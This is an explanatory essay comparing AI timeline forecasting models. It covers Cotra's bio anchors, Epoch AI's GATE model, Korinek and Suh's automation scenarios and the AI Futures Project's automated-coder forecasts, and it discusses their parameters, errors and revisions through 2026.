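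The measured totals differ because Crox multiplies threefold growth in algorithms by 4 for physical computation, while Alexander multiplies it by 3.6. Epoch AI's measurements are not quite consistent with each other. Its headline figures of 2.6-fold growth in spending and 4.6-fold growth in physical computation would require computation per dollar to grow by nearly 80% a year. Its separate estimate for hardware is 35%, though Crox learned from Epoch AI that this depends on which years one compares. Alexander also lists longer training runs, a source of growth that Cotra and Davidson both left out.

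Crox describes progress as five times faster than the model's projection, based on effective compute growing 12-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. But the time needed to reach a compute requirement depends on how many orders of magnitude are gained each year. That rate was 1.08 instead of 0.40, or 2.7 times as fast as projected. On Alexander's figures, it was less than twice as fast.

Cotra projected about sixfold growth a year up to 2025 and 2.6-fold a year afterwards, and a single expected rate also hides that slowdown. Her projection was therefore closer for the years already measured than either comparison suggests. Her larger error was expecting growth to slow after 2025.

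### Why algorithmic progress was the outlier

Compounded over five years, the error in spending is about fourfold. The error in hardware is 10% to 160%, depending on the Epoch AI estimate used, and the error in algorithms is about 65-fold, even with the higher of the two expected rates.

Hardware was the easiest input to project. Records of chip prices go back decades, and the growth rate has changed slowly over that time, so a projection based on it is unlikely to be far wrong five years later. Cotra's doubling time of 2.5 years is close to the 2.3 years implied by Epoch AI's figure of 35% growth per year.

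The record of spending was much shorter, but Cotra had also considered how much companies could afford. Alexander credits her and Davidson with more or less predicting the boom in data centres.

For algorithms, she had neither a long record nor an argument about what was possible. She relied mainly on the ImageNet measurements, but used her judgement to assume slower progress than they showed. That adjustment explains less than a third of the error. The measured halving time of 16 months means efficiency grows about 1.7-fold a year, so even an unadjusted forecast would have been well short of threefold. Most of the error comes from using image recognition to predict progress in language models.

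Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy goal by 2019. Researchers had already found most of the simple improvements, whereas harder tasks still had plenty of room for progress. He cites later research in which the apparent rate of progress varies tenfold with task difficulty. Cotra had expected the opposite error, that narrow benchmarks would exaggerate progress.

Some of Cotra's readers noticed the weakness in her estimate of algorithmic progress. The blogger Nostalgebraist mainly objected that the forecast depended on Moore's Law, but remarked in passing that the algorithmic part rested on a single paper about image classifiers. Alexander also credits Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, with guessing that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, although Hobbhahn had two more years of data. Alexander thinks that if Cotra had entered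 the growth rates as distributions, a formal sensitivity analysis would probably have shown that algorithmic progress was crucial.

### Objections to the retrospective

Alexander concludes that Cotra's method worked and that one badly estimated input made its answer wrong. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disagrees on both counts. It argues that averaging the anchors helps only if the process that produced them was sound, and that counting the computation of prehistoric nematodes is a sign that it wasn't. Alexander had answered this kind of criticism by saying that the extreme anchors roughly cancel, leaving the forecast close to what the medium-horizon anchor gives alone. That is true of the median, but it is no reason to trust the medium-horizon anchor.

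The post also attributes much of the recent speed-up to test-time compute, which lets a trained model think longer before it answers. It estimates that GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. If models improved that much with so little extra training, the size of the training run is no longer a good measure of progress. A commenter replied that long thinking soon costs more than hiring a person, so it provides a one-off gain of about two years.

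This objection has more force against Cotra than against Davidson, whose model already includes longer thinking as a substitute for training.

Alexander's argument about horizons is less convincing. He concludes that Cotra's short-horizon anchor is ruled out because METR's tests show that AI can already do most tasks that take people a few seconds. But Cotra's horizon is the length of the training examples, not of the tasks the finished system can do. Under that anchor, a brain-sized network trained on brief examples would be transformative, at a median of 10^31 FLOP. Crox put the systems of late 2024 at 10^27 effective FLOP, so nobody had yet trained a system at that scale.

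### How fast algorithms improve now

The threefold rate that both writers call measured is very uncertain. Epoch AI's earlier work, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, put the halving time at about 8 months, or 2.8-fold a year, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated about sixfold a year, again with wide uncertainty. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has estimated 16-fold to 60-fold for catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the computation needed to match what an earlier system could do.

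Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Developers can catch up to existing models much faster than they can advance the frontier, because they know the goal is achievable and can train on the output of stronger models. A forecast of AGI needs the frontier rate, since there is no earlier system to imitate. It's also hard to separate better algorithms from better training data, as Crox notes of Epoch AI's work. Counting both gives a higher figure than counting only changes to the network and the training method.

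Experiments with small models can also miss most of the advantage of transformers, which do better than older kinds of network at today's scale but worse at small scale. Crox points out that estimates of progress can also be too high. Some gains come from tuning the settings of one particular model and don't carry over to the next. Critics of Epoch AI's method have argued that it overestimates progress by counting improvements in how efficiently existing models run, so Crox's conservative scenario halves the rate.

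*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* instead multiplies the gains from individual innovations, using work by Gundlach and colleagues. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, contribute a factor of perhaps 3. Five smaller changes, including better tokenizers and learning-rate schedules, contribute less than 1.5 in total, and the post includes a guessed factor of 2 for tricks that Gundlach and colleagues didn't cover. The combined gain is about ninefold, equal to two years of progress at threefold per year.

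The post treats methods for handling long texts separately. Beyond a fairly short text length, the original transformer needed so much memory that its chips sat almost idle. The methods that removed this limit were equivalent to an enormous amount of extra computation on tasks that need a long document but to almost none on short questions, so no single multiplier can describe both cases.

These disagreements could move Crox's date by several years. The table assumes that physical computation grows fourfold a year and that 5.3 orders of magnitude remained at the end of 2024. It leaves out any feedback from AI to research.

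| Algorithmic progress per year | Growth of effective compute per year | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 6-fold | 6.8 |
| 3-fold | 12-fold | 4.9 |
| 6-fold | 24-fold | 3.8 |
| 16-fold | 64-fold | 2.9 |
| 60-fold | 240-fold | 2.2 |

The lower rows probably exaggerate the effect, because the gap shouldn't stay fixed when the rate changes. If algorithms have been improving 16-fold a year, the progress from GPT-3 to the systems of 2024 took far more effective compute than Crox's figures imply. Each order of magnitude would have produced less improvement, so the remaining gap to full automation should be larger. Davidson's estimate of the gap doesn't adjust for this, so a modeller who raises the algorithmic rate also has to re-estimate the gap.

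## GATE, an economic model of AI automation, 2025

Cotra, Davidson and Crox each had to assume how fast spending on AI would grow. In March 2025 Epoch AI released GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), a model that calculates this growth by working out how much an economy would invest if AI's future value were known in advance. Economists call a quantity "endogenous" if the model calculates it. Epoch AI described the model in the paper *GATE* (2025) and put an interactive version online. Its documentation credits Ege Erdil with starting the project. The team also included Tamay Besiroglu, Matthew Barnett and Anson Ho, who had earlier worked on the Direct Approach or on measuring algorithmic progress.

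GATE's target is AI that can do essentially all tasks in the economy, a broader target than Davidson's, which covered only cognitive tasks.

### From money to effective compute

GATE has three modules, for AI development, automation and the wider economy. In the development module, the economy can spend money on chips, on research into better chips and on research into better algorithms. Both kinds of research follow the same rule:

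```
yearly growth of efficiency = θ × efficiency^(−φ) × (research spending)^λ
```

φ sets how much harder progress gets as the technology improves, λ sets how much extra money speeds up progress, and θ is a constant that makes the formula match current growth. This is Davidson's semi-endogenous growth model in different notation. GATE also slows growth as a technology nears its ceiling, so a technology that is halfway there in orders of magnitude improves at half the speed it otherwise would.

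In GATE, better algorithms make every chip already in use more productive, whereas better chip designs help only with later purchases. About 30% of the chips drop out of use each year. Buying new ones quickly costs extra because the supply chain is slow to expand. At the default settings, an economy that added chips at a yearly rate equal to its existing stock would pay ten times what they would cost at a slow pace.

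### From effective compute to automated tasks

The automation module contains the function that links computation to work. Below a starting point, AI can do a fixed share of tasks, f0. Above the training requirement T, it can do all of them. In between, the share rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute, C:

```
share automated = f0 + (1 − f0) × (log C − log start) / (log T − log start)
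```

By default, f0 is 10%, T is 10^36.5 FLOP and the starting point is about six orders of magnitude lower, at 10^30.5. When C reaches 10^33.5, halfway between the two on a log scale, AI can do 10% + 90% × 3/6 = 55% of tasks. Each further order of magnitude adds 15 percentage points. Davidson measured his effective FLOP gap from the 20% point. Measured the same way, GATE's gap is 5.3 orders of magnitude, compared with his four.

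C isn't just the size of the largest training run, because longer thinking can make up for a smaller run, as in Davidson's model:

```
C = largest training run × (extra computation per task)^(1/2)
```

The extra computation can go up to a factor of 10^5, which has the same effect as 2.5 orders of magnitude more training computation. A training run of 10^34 effective FLOP is therefore enough to automate everything, if developers can afford to run the resulting system.

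The rest of the available computation runs "digital workers". Replacing one person takes 10^15 FLOP a year on the easiest tasks and 10^24 on the hardest. The simulation starts with 10^28 effective FLOP a year for running AI. If a system could already do the hardest task, that computation could run only 10,000 digital workers on it.

The economic module combines human and digital workers with capital such as buildings and machines. By default, displaced workers move to the remaining tasks immediately, as in Davidson's model. If half of tasks are automated and digital workers are unlimited, total labour input rises at most about sixfold, compared with eightfold in Davidson's model. Davidson guessed his limit, while GATE's comes from economists' estimates of how easily one input to production can replace another.

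### A planner instead of a spending path

GATE has no companies or markets. A single imaginary planner runs the world economy for the benefit of a typical household. Each year the planner divides output among consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and other capital, and divides the available computation between training AI and running it. The aim is to maximise

```
welfare = sum over all years of e^(−(β − g)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η)
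```

where c is consumption per person in year t and g is population growth. The discount rate β is 5% a year, and η, about 1.45, sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The problem is too complicated to solve with algebra. The software starts from a guessed plan for the next 160 years and keeps making small changes that raise welfare until it can't find any more.

Spending in GATE depends on everything else in the model, including the training requirement. In Cotra's model, a lower requirement brings the date forward only because less compute is needed. In GATE, it also makes the rewards arrive sooner, which changes how much the planner invests.

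The planner is also given the exact requirement from the beginning, so it invests long before AI earns anything. According to Epoch AI's launch post, also titled *GATE* (2025), at the default settings the planner immediately puts 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into developing AI. That is about a hundred times the simulation's starting level of $200 billion a year for computing hardware. Epoch AI calls this result unrealistic and attributes it partly to the assumption that AI without a body can do every job, when many jobs would need robots.

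Two optional settings restrain the planner. One reduces the apparent value of research, by default to an eighth of its true value, because a real company can't capture all the benefits of its discoveries. The other makes the planner unsure whether automation will level off before it reaches 100%. The planner can rule out leveling off at a given point only after training a system large enough to pass that point, which makes investing riskier.

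GATE's calculated forecast for spending, a hundredfold jump in the first year, is much worse than the one Cotra made by judgement.

### Where the defaults come from

Appendix D of the paper gives a default value and a reason for nearly every parameter. The following parameters most affect the date of full automation.

| Parameter | Default | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Training requirement | 10^36.5 effective FLOP (range 10^33 to 10^41) | Cotra's distribution |
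| Effective FLOP gap | 55% of the distance from the largest run to the requirement | Davidson's concept with a new value |
| Share of tasks automated at the start | 10% | New, from chip spending and a study of past automation |
| Ceiling on hardware | 10^23 FLOP a year per dollar | Davidson's method with Epoch AI's estimate of chips' energy limits |
| Return to hardware research | 5.2 | Davidson's value |
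| Starting growth of hardware efficiency | 27.5% a year | Same rate as Cotra's and Davidson's |
| Return to software research | 1.25 | A 2024 study by Erdil and others |
| Starting growth of software efficiency | 70% a year | In line with measurements from 2020 to 2024 |
| Running AI on the hardest task | 10^24 FLOP a year | Carlsmith's brain estimate, raised |
| Largest training run at the start | 5×10^25 FLOP | Epoch AI's estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra |

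Epoch AI raised Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computation, about 3×10^22 FLOP a year, by one to two orders of magnitude. The raised estimate is about three times Cotra's figure for the speed of a transformative model.

The growth rates are continuous, so 70% a year means software efficiency doubles every year. That is faster than any of Cotra's rates but much slower than the threefold growth Crox used.

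The software return of 1.25 is also Davidson's default, but Epoch AI took it from later research on several kinds of software, including computer vision and computer chess.

GATE starts from Davidson's hardware return of 5.2 but in effect lowers it to 1.8. Epoch AI first took a λ of 0.4, estimated from the chess program Stockfish, and set φ to 0.4 / 5.2, or 0.0769. It then cut λ to 0.14, because extra research money buys a less than proportional increase in research labour, but left φ unchanged. As a result, 1% growth in research spending leads to 1.8% growth in hardware efficiency in the long run (0.14 / 0.0769). The same cut reduces the software return from 1.25 to 0.44. Davidson had already measured his 5.2 against research spending, so it isn't clear that the hardware figure needed this adjustment.

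Epoch AI calculated the hardware ceiling by multiplying the most computation a chip could do per joule by the number of joules a dollar might one day buy. The result is about 10^24 FLOP per dollar, which matches Cotra's ceiling. This is equivalent to 10^23 FLOP per dollar per year if a chip lasts ten years. But the calculation uses the energy limit for very low-precision arithmetic (4 bits per number). The appendix also gives a limit for 16-bit arithmetic, which would lower the ceiling about tenfold.

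The appendix isn't always consistent about what the defaults are.

| Parameter | In the tables | In the text |
|---|---|---|
| λ for software research | 0.0625 | 0.14 |
| Software research spending at the start | $5 billion a year | $10 billion a year |
| Effective FLOP gap, as a share of the distance | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| World output at the start | $110 trillion | $105 trillion |
| η, which sets how fast consumption loses value | 1.45 | 1.45 and 1.5 |
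| Ceiling on software efficiency, relative to 2025 | 10^4 | 10^5 |

Most of these look like slips. The appendix's value of θ for software can be reproduced only with a λ of 0.14 and spending of $5 billion, but the text's explanations support 0.55 and $110 trillion. Epoch AI calls the software ceiling highly speculative and offers three arguments, which suggest room for 10, 12 and 4 more orders of magnitude. The second compares Davidson's requirement of 10^36 FLOP with Cotra's figure for the computation a brain does in 30 years.

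### Which year's FLOP?

Cotra's requirement is the computation needed with the algorithms of 2020. GATE sets software efficiency to 1 at the start of 2025, so its requirement should be the computation needed with the algorithms of 2025. Anyone who moves a requirement from Cotra's model to GATE has to reduce it to account for five years of algorithmic progress.

The appendix shows no such step. It describes 10^36.5 as a rough central estimate from Cotra, and the model uses that value directly. Epoch AI's documentation refers readers to the paper for the reasoning behind each parameter. The starting point is also unadjusted. The 5×10^25 FLOP for the largest run is the physical computation used to train Gemini Ultra, without the credit for better algorithms that Crox gave to recent runs.

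The size of the error depends on how fast algorithms improved between 2020 and 2025.

| Algorithmic progress, 2020 to 2025 | Orders of magnitude to subtract | Requirement with 2025 algorithms (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every two years (Cotra) | 0.75 | 10^35.7 |
| Doubling every year (GATE's starting rate) | 1.5 | 10^35 |
| Threefold every year (Crox) | 2.4 | 10^34.1 |

The median should take into account algorithmic progress since 2020, which can only lower the requirement. A correction of two orders of magnitude matters even though the permitted range covers eight, because the range represents uncertainty about the requirement, while the direction of this correction is known.

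The default also looks high before any correction, because it exceeds both Cotra's median (near 10^35 FLOP) and Davidson's (about 10^36). GATE's target includes physical work, which could justify a higher figure, but Epoch AI doesn't make that argument. With Cotra's median and threefold yearly progress, the requirement would be about 10^32.6 FLOP, nearly four orders of magnitude below the default.

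GATE's permitted range starts at 10^33, which excludes the medians of Cotra's lifetime and short-horizon anchors, to which she gave a quarter of her weight. It also excludes the 2×10^32 that Crox used in the same year.

### The 2034 date

GATE predicts AGI in 2034 with its median parameters, according to *AI Futures Model* (2025), which introduces a newer model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo. Epoch AI's own launch post is less specific. It says that even under conservative assumptions, the world could gather enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, and that economic growth during automation would be 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year. Epoch AI doesn't present any of this as its own forecast and recommends using the model to study general patterns rather than to get exact numbers.

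With the maximum amount of extra thinking, the largest run has to grow from 5×10^25 to 10^34 effective FLOP, or 8.3 orders of magnitude. If that takes nine years, each order of magnitude takes about 1.1 years. By this rough calculation, correcting the base year would lower the requirement enough to move the date from 2034 to about 2032 at GATE's rate of algorithmic progress, or to 2031 at the threefold rate.

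The true response could be larger or smaller, because growth isn't steady and the planner would choose a different plan. The rule certainly fails for much higher requirements, because algorithms reach their maximum efficiency and any further increase has to come from physical computation. Even at the default requirement, with algorithms 10^4 times as efficient as in 2025 and the maximum amount of extra thinking, the largest run needs 10^30 physical FLOP. The *GATE* paper mentions research suggesting that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training between 10^28 and 10^31 FLOP, but the model doesn't include this limit.

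The planner's first-year spending is too high, which shifts the date in the other direction. It puts 20% of world output into AI in 2025, which didn't happen, and a run that began with realistic spending would reach full automation later. The 2034 date therefore depends on both this spending and a requirement that is probably too high, and the two errors are unlikely to cancel exactly.

### Two reviews

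Epoch AI published two reviews of the paper. One, *Comments from Ryan*, is by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who spent about three hours on the paper and skipped parts of it. He thought GATE showed better than earlier models how revenue from AI pays for more chip factories, but he found it hard to tell what else was new compared with Davidson's model. He also complained of "fatal assumptions" that amounted to ignoring AI systems that work faster or better than people. When he ran the online model's 95th-percentile scenario, the result was much less aggressive than his own median.

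The research equations explain much of this. In Davidson's model, AI takes over research tasks, so the supply of researchers grows with the supply of AI. In GATE, the input to research is money. AI speeds up research only by making the economy richer, and because λ is 0.14, spending a thousand times as much on research makes progress just 2.6 times faster. The AI Futures Project describes both models as dividing research into tasks, but only Davidson's does. Epoch AI chose money as the input partly to avoid tracking human and AI researchers separately. This choice removes most of the feedback that Davidson added to Cotra's calculation, and I think Greenblatt was right to see it as the central weakness for anyone interested in takeoff.

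Epoch AI's other published review is unsigned, but it is presumably by the economist Ben Golub, whom Epoch AI thanks alongside Greenblatt. The reviewer was much more positive, expecting GATE to become a benchmark for economists and singling out its distinction between software advances, which improve all existing chips, and hardware advances, which improve only new ones. The reviewer's main worry was that GATE uses a single constant for how far human and AI work depend on each other. AI that now does routine work for experienced staff might later manage or replace them, and the reviewer thought several of the model's predictions could change if that constant varied.

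He also wanted a clearer account of why a larger model should need less computation to do a given task, when developers usually charge the most to run their largest models. The tradeoff between training and runtime computation affects the projected date because it reduces the computation needed for the training run by 2.5 orders of magnitude.

### Korinek and Suh's tasks in compute space

GATE's automation function resembles the one in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), which examines what happens to wages as AI approaches the ability to do everything people do. Korinek and Suh divide all human work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity. Their preferred measure of complexity is the computation a machine needs to do the task. In their model, machines can do every task below a complexity threshold that rises exponentially over time.

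The outcome depends on whether the complexity of tasks has an upper limit. If it doesn't, some work always remains for people, and wages may rise forever. If it does, full automation arrives in a finite time and wages collapse. Korinek and Suh cite Carlsmith's report to support the idea of a limit, since a brain can do only so much computation, but they don't use his estimate of how much.

Wages can fall well before that point. Labour keeps its advantage over capital only while

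```
capital / labour > share automated / (1 − share automated)
```

If there are ten units of capital for each unit of labour, labour loses its advantage once machines can do ten elevenths of all tasks. In one example, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85%. More capital raises the threshold, so the path of wages depends on how fast automation advances relative to investment. GATE can't model these wage changes because it represents a planned economy, which has no wages.

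In Korinek and Suh's two AGI scenarios, as in GATE, the share of automated tasks rises linearly with the logarithm of computation. But Korinek and Suh use the computation needed to perform a task, while GATE mainly uses the computation needed to train a system that can perform it.

The dates also have different origins. Korinek and Suh chose 20 years for one scenario and 5 for the other because the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had said in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. They then set the most complex task at the level the threshold would reach by that date. If the threshold starts at 1, the share of tasks automated after t years is t/20 or t/5, regardless of the growth rate of computation.

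The two groups knew each other's work. Korinek and Suh thank Davidson and Besiroglu for comments, and Korinek later gave feedback on GATE. In both models, computation determines which tasks machines can do. If Cotra's training requirement is wrong by several orders of magnitude, GATE's date moves by years, while Korinek and Suh's scenarios still end after 5 and 20 years.

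## The AI Futures Model, 2025 to 2026

Cotra, Davidson and the GATE team based their training requirement on the brain, while Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, bases it on the length of the tasks that AI systems can already finish. The group's model still measures progress in effective compute and uses research equations like Davidson's. But it forecasts a narrower event than the earlier models did, the point at which an AI company no longer needs human programmers.

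### Time horizons and AI 2027

METR gives AI systems software tasks, measures or estimates how long skilled people need for each one, and fits a curve relating success rate to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is shorter because it requires more reliability. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written after she joined METR, Cotra (2026) puts the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours. Horizons doubled a little less than twice a year between 2019 and 2025.

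In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. The accompanying timelines model forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI as productive as a company would be with 30 times as many programmers, each as good as its best one and 30 times as fast. The simpler of the model's two versions extended METR's time horizon trend to the horizon such a system would need. With median settings, it gave September 2028 if horizons kept doubling at a steady rate and January 2027 if each doubling took less time than the last.

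The second kind of growth, called superexponential, reaches infinity on a fixed date. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first. A critic objected that this feature largely determined the model's early dates, almost regardless of how capable current systems were. One of the model's authors conceded that it behaved unreasonably when the starting horizon was very low, but he still thought the early dates were plausible.

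### A requirement without the brain

In the December 2025 model, the main milestone is the automated coder. This is an AI that can replace an AI company's whole coding staff while using 5% of the company's computation, and it doesn't have to be as efficient as a superhuman coder. The AI Futures Project sets the requirement roughly as follows:

1. Relate the 80% horizons of past systems to their effective compute.
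2. Decide what horizon an automated coder would need.
3. Extend the relationship to that horizon and read off the effective compute.
4. Simulate when the leading company gets there.

This avoids a problem with GATE, whose requirement and starting point refer to the algorithms of different years. Here both are on the same scale, so an error that affects every estimate of effective compute cancels out, as in Crox's calculation. The disputed rate of algorithmic progress also matters less, because assuming a faster past rate raises the requirement too, and the forecast date changes only if growth speeds up or slows down.

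The second step is the weak point. Kokotajlo asked in December whether a horizon of one month was enough or whether a horizon of 100 years was needed. The answer matters much more under steady growth. The table below is a simplified illustration in calendar time, whereas the model works in effective compute. It assumes a current horizon of one hour, a first doubling that takes four months and 2,000 working hours in a year.

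| Horizon an automated coder needs | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 30 months | 22 months |
| 1 year | 44 months | 27 months |
| 100 years | 70 months | 34 months |

The model's developers prefer superexponential growth because they expect AI eventually to beat people at coding tasks of any length. Kokotajlo interprets a horizon as the task length beyond which an employer would do better to hire a person. A system that beats people at every length would therefore have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling can never reach. This is a good argument that growth must become superexponential at some point, but it doesn't show that this will happen within the next few years.

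METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the model's dependence on how much easier each doubling gets. Changing only that setting can move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. With Kokotajlo's other settings, steady doubling delayed it by five years, to 2034. When he also used the faster doubling time of about four months seen since 2024, the date moved back to 2030. He wasn't sure that the faster rate would last, because companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success, and they couldn't keep expanding it at that pace once it made up most of their training.

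### From research effort to software progress

The rest of the model calculates how quickly effective compute grows. In simplified form:

```
effective compute = training computation × software efficiency
research effort   = experiments run × research taste
growth of software efficiency = constant × research effort / (software efficiency)^β
```

Research taste is skill at choosing research directions and experiments, and at learning from the results. The number of experiments a company can run depends on its coding labour and computation. As effective compute rises, AI can do more coding tasks, and people move to the ones that remain. Better coding speeds up experiments, but computation increasingly limits their number.

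The last line has the same form as Davidson's semi-endogenous equation. A positive β means that further progress gets harder. The April model mistakenly left out this effect, so if AI permanently doubled the pace of research, software would improve twice as fast forever. In the December model, which is closer to Davidson's on this point, the same doubling speeds up progress at first, but the gain fades as improvements become harder to find.

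The correction made a large difference. With median settings, the new model gives December 2031 for a superhuman coder, nearly five years later than the April model with superexponential growth. The authors divide the change as follows:

- About two years come from weaker effects of AI on research before the milestone, including the mistake about diminishing returns and a bug in how the old model filled in the years between.
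- About one year comes from slower projected growth in the leading company's computation and staff.
- About one year comes from counting computation for experiments as an input to research.
- About one year comes from other settings, mainly those for the horizon trend.

So most of the delay came from repairing the model rather than from new evidence about AI.

After the automated coder, the model tracks a "superhuman AI researcher", which also matches the best human researcher's research taste and makes human researchers unnecessary. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on how fast AI's taste improves. With Lifland's median settings, each doubling of software efficiency improves taste by about 19%, but the next doubling needs about 24% more research effort. Taste alone therefore can't keep progress accelerating in the median case, though it does in 38% of the simulations. Lifland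 gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within a year and a 60% chance within three years.

### Where the values come from

"The AI Futures Model" describes only some of its numbers as based on data and the rest as "intuitive guesses". Each forecaster runs the model with his own settings.

| Component | What the December model uses | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of progress | Effective compute | Cotra's and Davidson's structure |
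| Requirement for an automated coder | Trend in 80% horizons, extended to a chosen horizon | METR's data and the authors' judgement |
| Growth of computation | A projection for the leading AI company | Authors' projection |
| Spending | No separate path in dollars | Replaced by the projection of computation |
| Algorithmic progress | A starting growth rate, then research effort | Forecaster's estimate, with an equation like Davidson's |
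| Return to research | Each doubling needs about 24% more effort | Authors' estimate |
| Improvement in research taste | How fast AI has passed through the human range on other measures | Historical data chosen by the authors |
| Research on chips, and the wider economy | Left out | Dropped from Davidson's model |

The two models count research differently, so the 24% is less optimistic than it looks next to Davidson's 74% for software. Davidson counted money or people. The AI Futures Project reduces the benefit of extra coders and computation before they enter the equation, so a given increase in resources adds less research effort.

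Epoch AI's data plays a smaller part in the AI Futures Model than in GATE. The model uses Epoch's revenue figures to cross-check its dates. Leading AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, and their revenue was growing about fourfold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, most of today's world output, around the end of 2031. The AI Futures Model acknowledges that every earlier fast-growing technology sector has eventually levelled off.

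The model leaves out chip research and the wider economy, which probably makes its slow simulations too slow. Lifland allowed for this when he put the chance of superintelligence within three years of an automated coder at 60%, up from the model's 43%.

### Forecasts up to August 2026

The project's forecasters publish both the dates the model produces with their individual settings and the dates they expect overall after considering what the model leaves out.

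| Published | Forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo, overall | Superhuman coder | 2028 |
| April 2025 | Lifland, overall | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo, model and overall | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| December 2025 | Lifland, model | Automated coder | Late 2030 |
| December 2025 | Lifland, overall | Automated coder | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo, overall | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
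| August 2026 | Kokotajlo, overall | Automated coder | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Halstead, overall | Automated coder | January 2029 |
| August 2026 | Lifland, overall | Automated coder | January 2030 |

None of these dates is for automating the whole economy, or even all cognitive work. A company could replace its programmers with AI and still need people to decide what to research, and most other employers might have changed little by then.

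Lifland added a year and a half to his model's December date because he expected undiscovered mistakes and thought a shortage of training data might slow progress. He had made a similar adjustment to the April model and was glad he had. His forecast was very uncertain, with a 90th percentile of 2085.

The next evidence seemed to support somewhat slower progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario's numerical forecasts for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that AI was advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, with more data, they had raised their estimate to about 75%.

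The time horizons METR measures were growing faster than their long-run trend. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median more than a year earlier, partly because of a shorter doubling time. He also lowered his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, based on judgement rather than measurement. At a steady four months per doubling, that change alone moves the forecast about six months earlier.

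### Running out of long tasks

By then the horizon was becoming hard to measure. METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, which is more than a year of progress even at four months per doubling. Cotra explains that the system had nearly exhausted METR's tasks, and that the suite has few very long tasks, many of which have only guesses for how long they take humans. In May 2026 METR warned on its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A horizon of one working year is about seven doublings above 16 hours.

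Kokotajlo had feared in December that METR would have to stop measuring horizons by 2027 because longer tasks are so expensive to build and test on people. Forecasters might then be unable to tell a steady trend from one about to accelerate sharply. He also noted that METR had timed people with more skill on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, and that its curve-fitting could lower a system's estimated horizon when the system improved at some tasks. He doubted that either problem mattered much in practice.

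The kind of task probably matters more. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer than METR's on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check, but it appears to be two or three times shorter on randomly chosen work inside AI companies. An automated coder has to do the whole job, so the shorter horizon seems more relevant, although a company could reorganise some of its work to make it easier to check.

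Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead accepted much of this criticism in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They listed two "huge weaknesses" of the horizon method: nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon is enough, and people disagree strongly about superexponential growth. They added two other ways of setting the requirement, one based on revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. METR's February critique had also recommended uplift as a more direct measure.

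In their simplified version, the amount of uplift above 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median settings are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder:

```
months left = doubling time × log2((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))
            = 5 × log2(19 / 1) ≈ 21
```

This gives May 2028. The date depends much less on the chosen threshold than the horizon method's date does under steady doubling. Raising the required uplift to 32, the full model's median, adds only three or four months.

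Current uplift is much harder to estimate. METR's study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 delays the date by about a year. Kokotajlo's doubling time also relies partly on surveys of Anthropic staff, who may overestimate how much AI helps them. He argues that a constant bias would still leave the growth rate roughly right, but enthusiasm for new tools could easily make the bias grow.

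Lifland and colleagues found that all three methods gave similar dates and called this "somewhat encouraging". The methods share the same equations for research and the same projections of computation, so an error in either would affect all three. Their new medians still differed by more than two years, and Lifland's 80% interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

### The November 2026 revision

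Less than three months later, the group revised its forecasts far more sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance of AI able to automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028. Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher had been about 2030, according to a statement the blogger Zvi quotes in *Quickly, There's No Time*. In August Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

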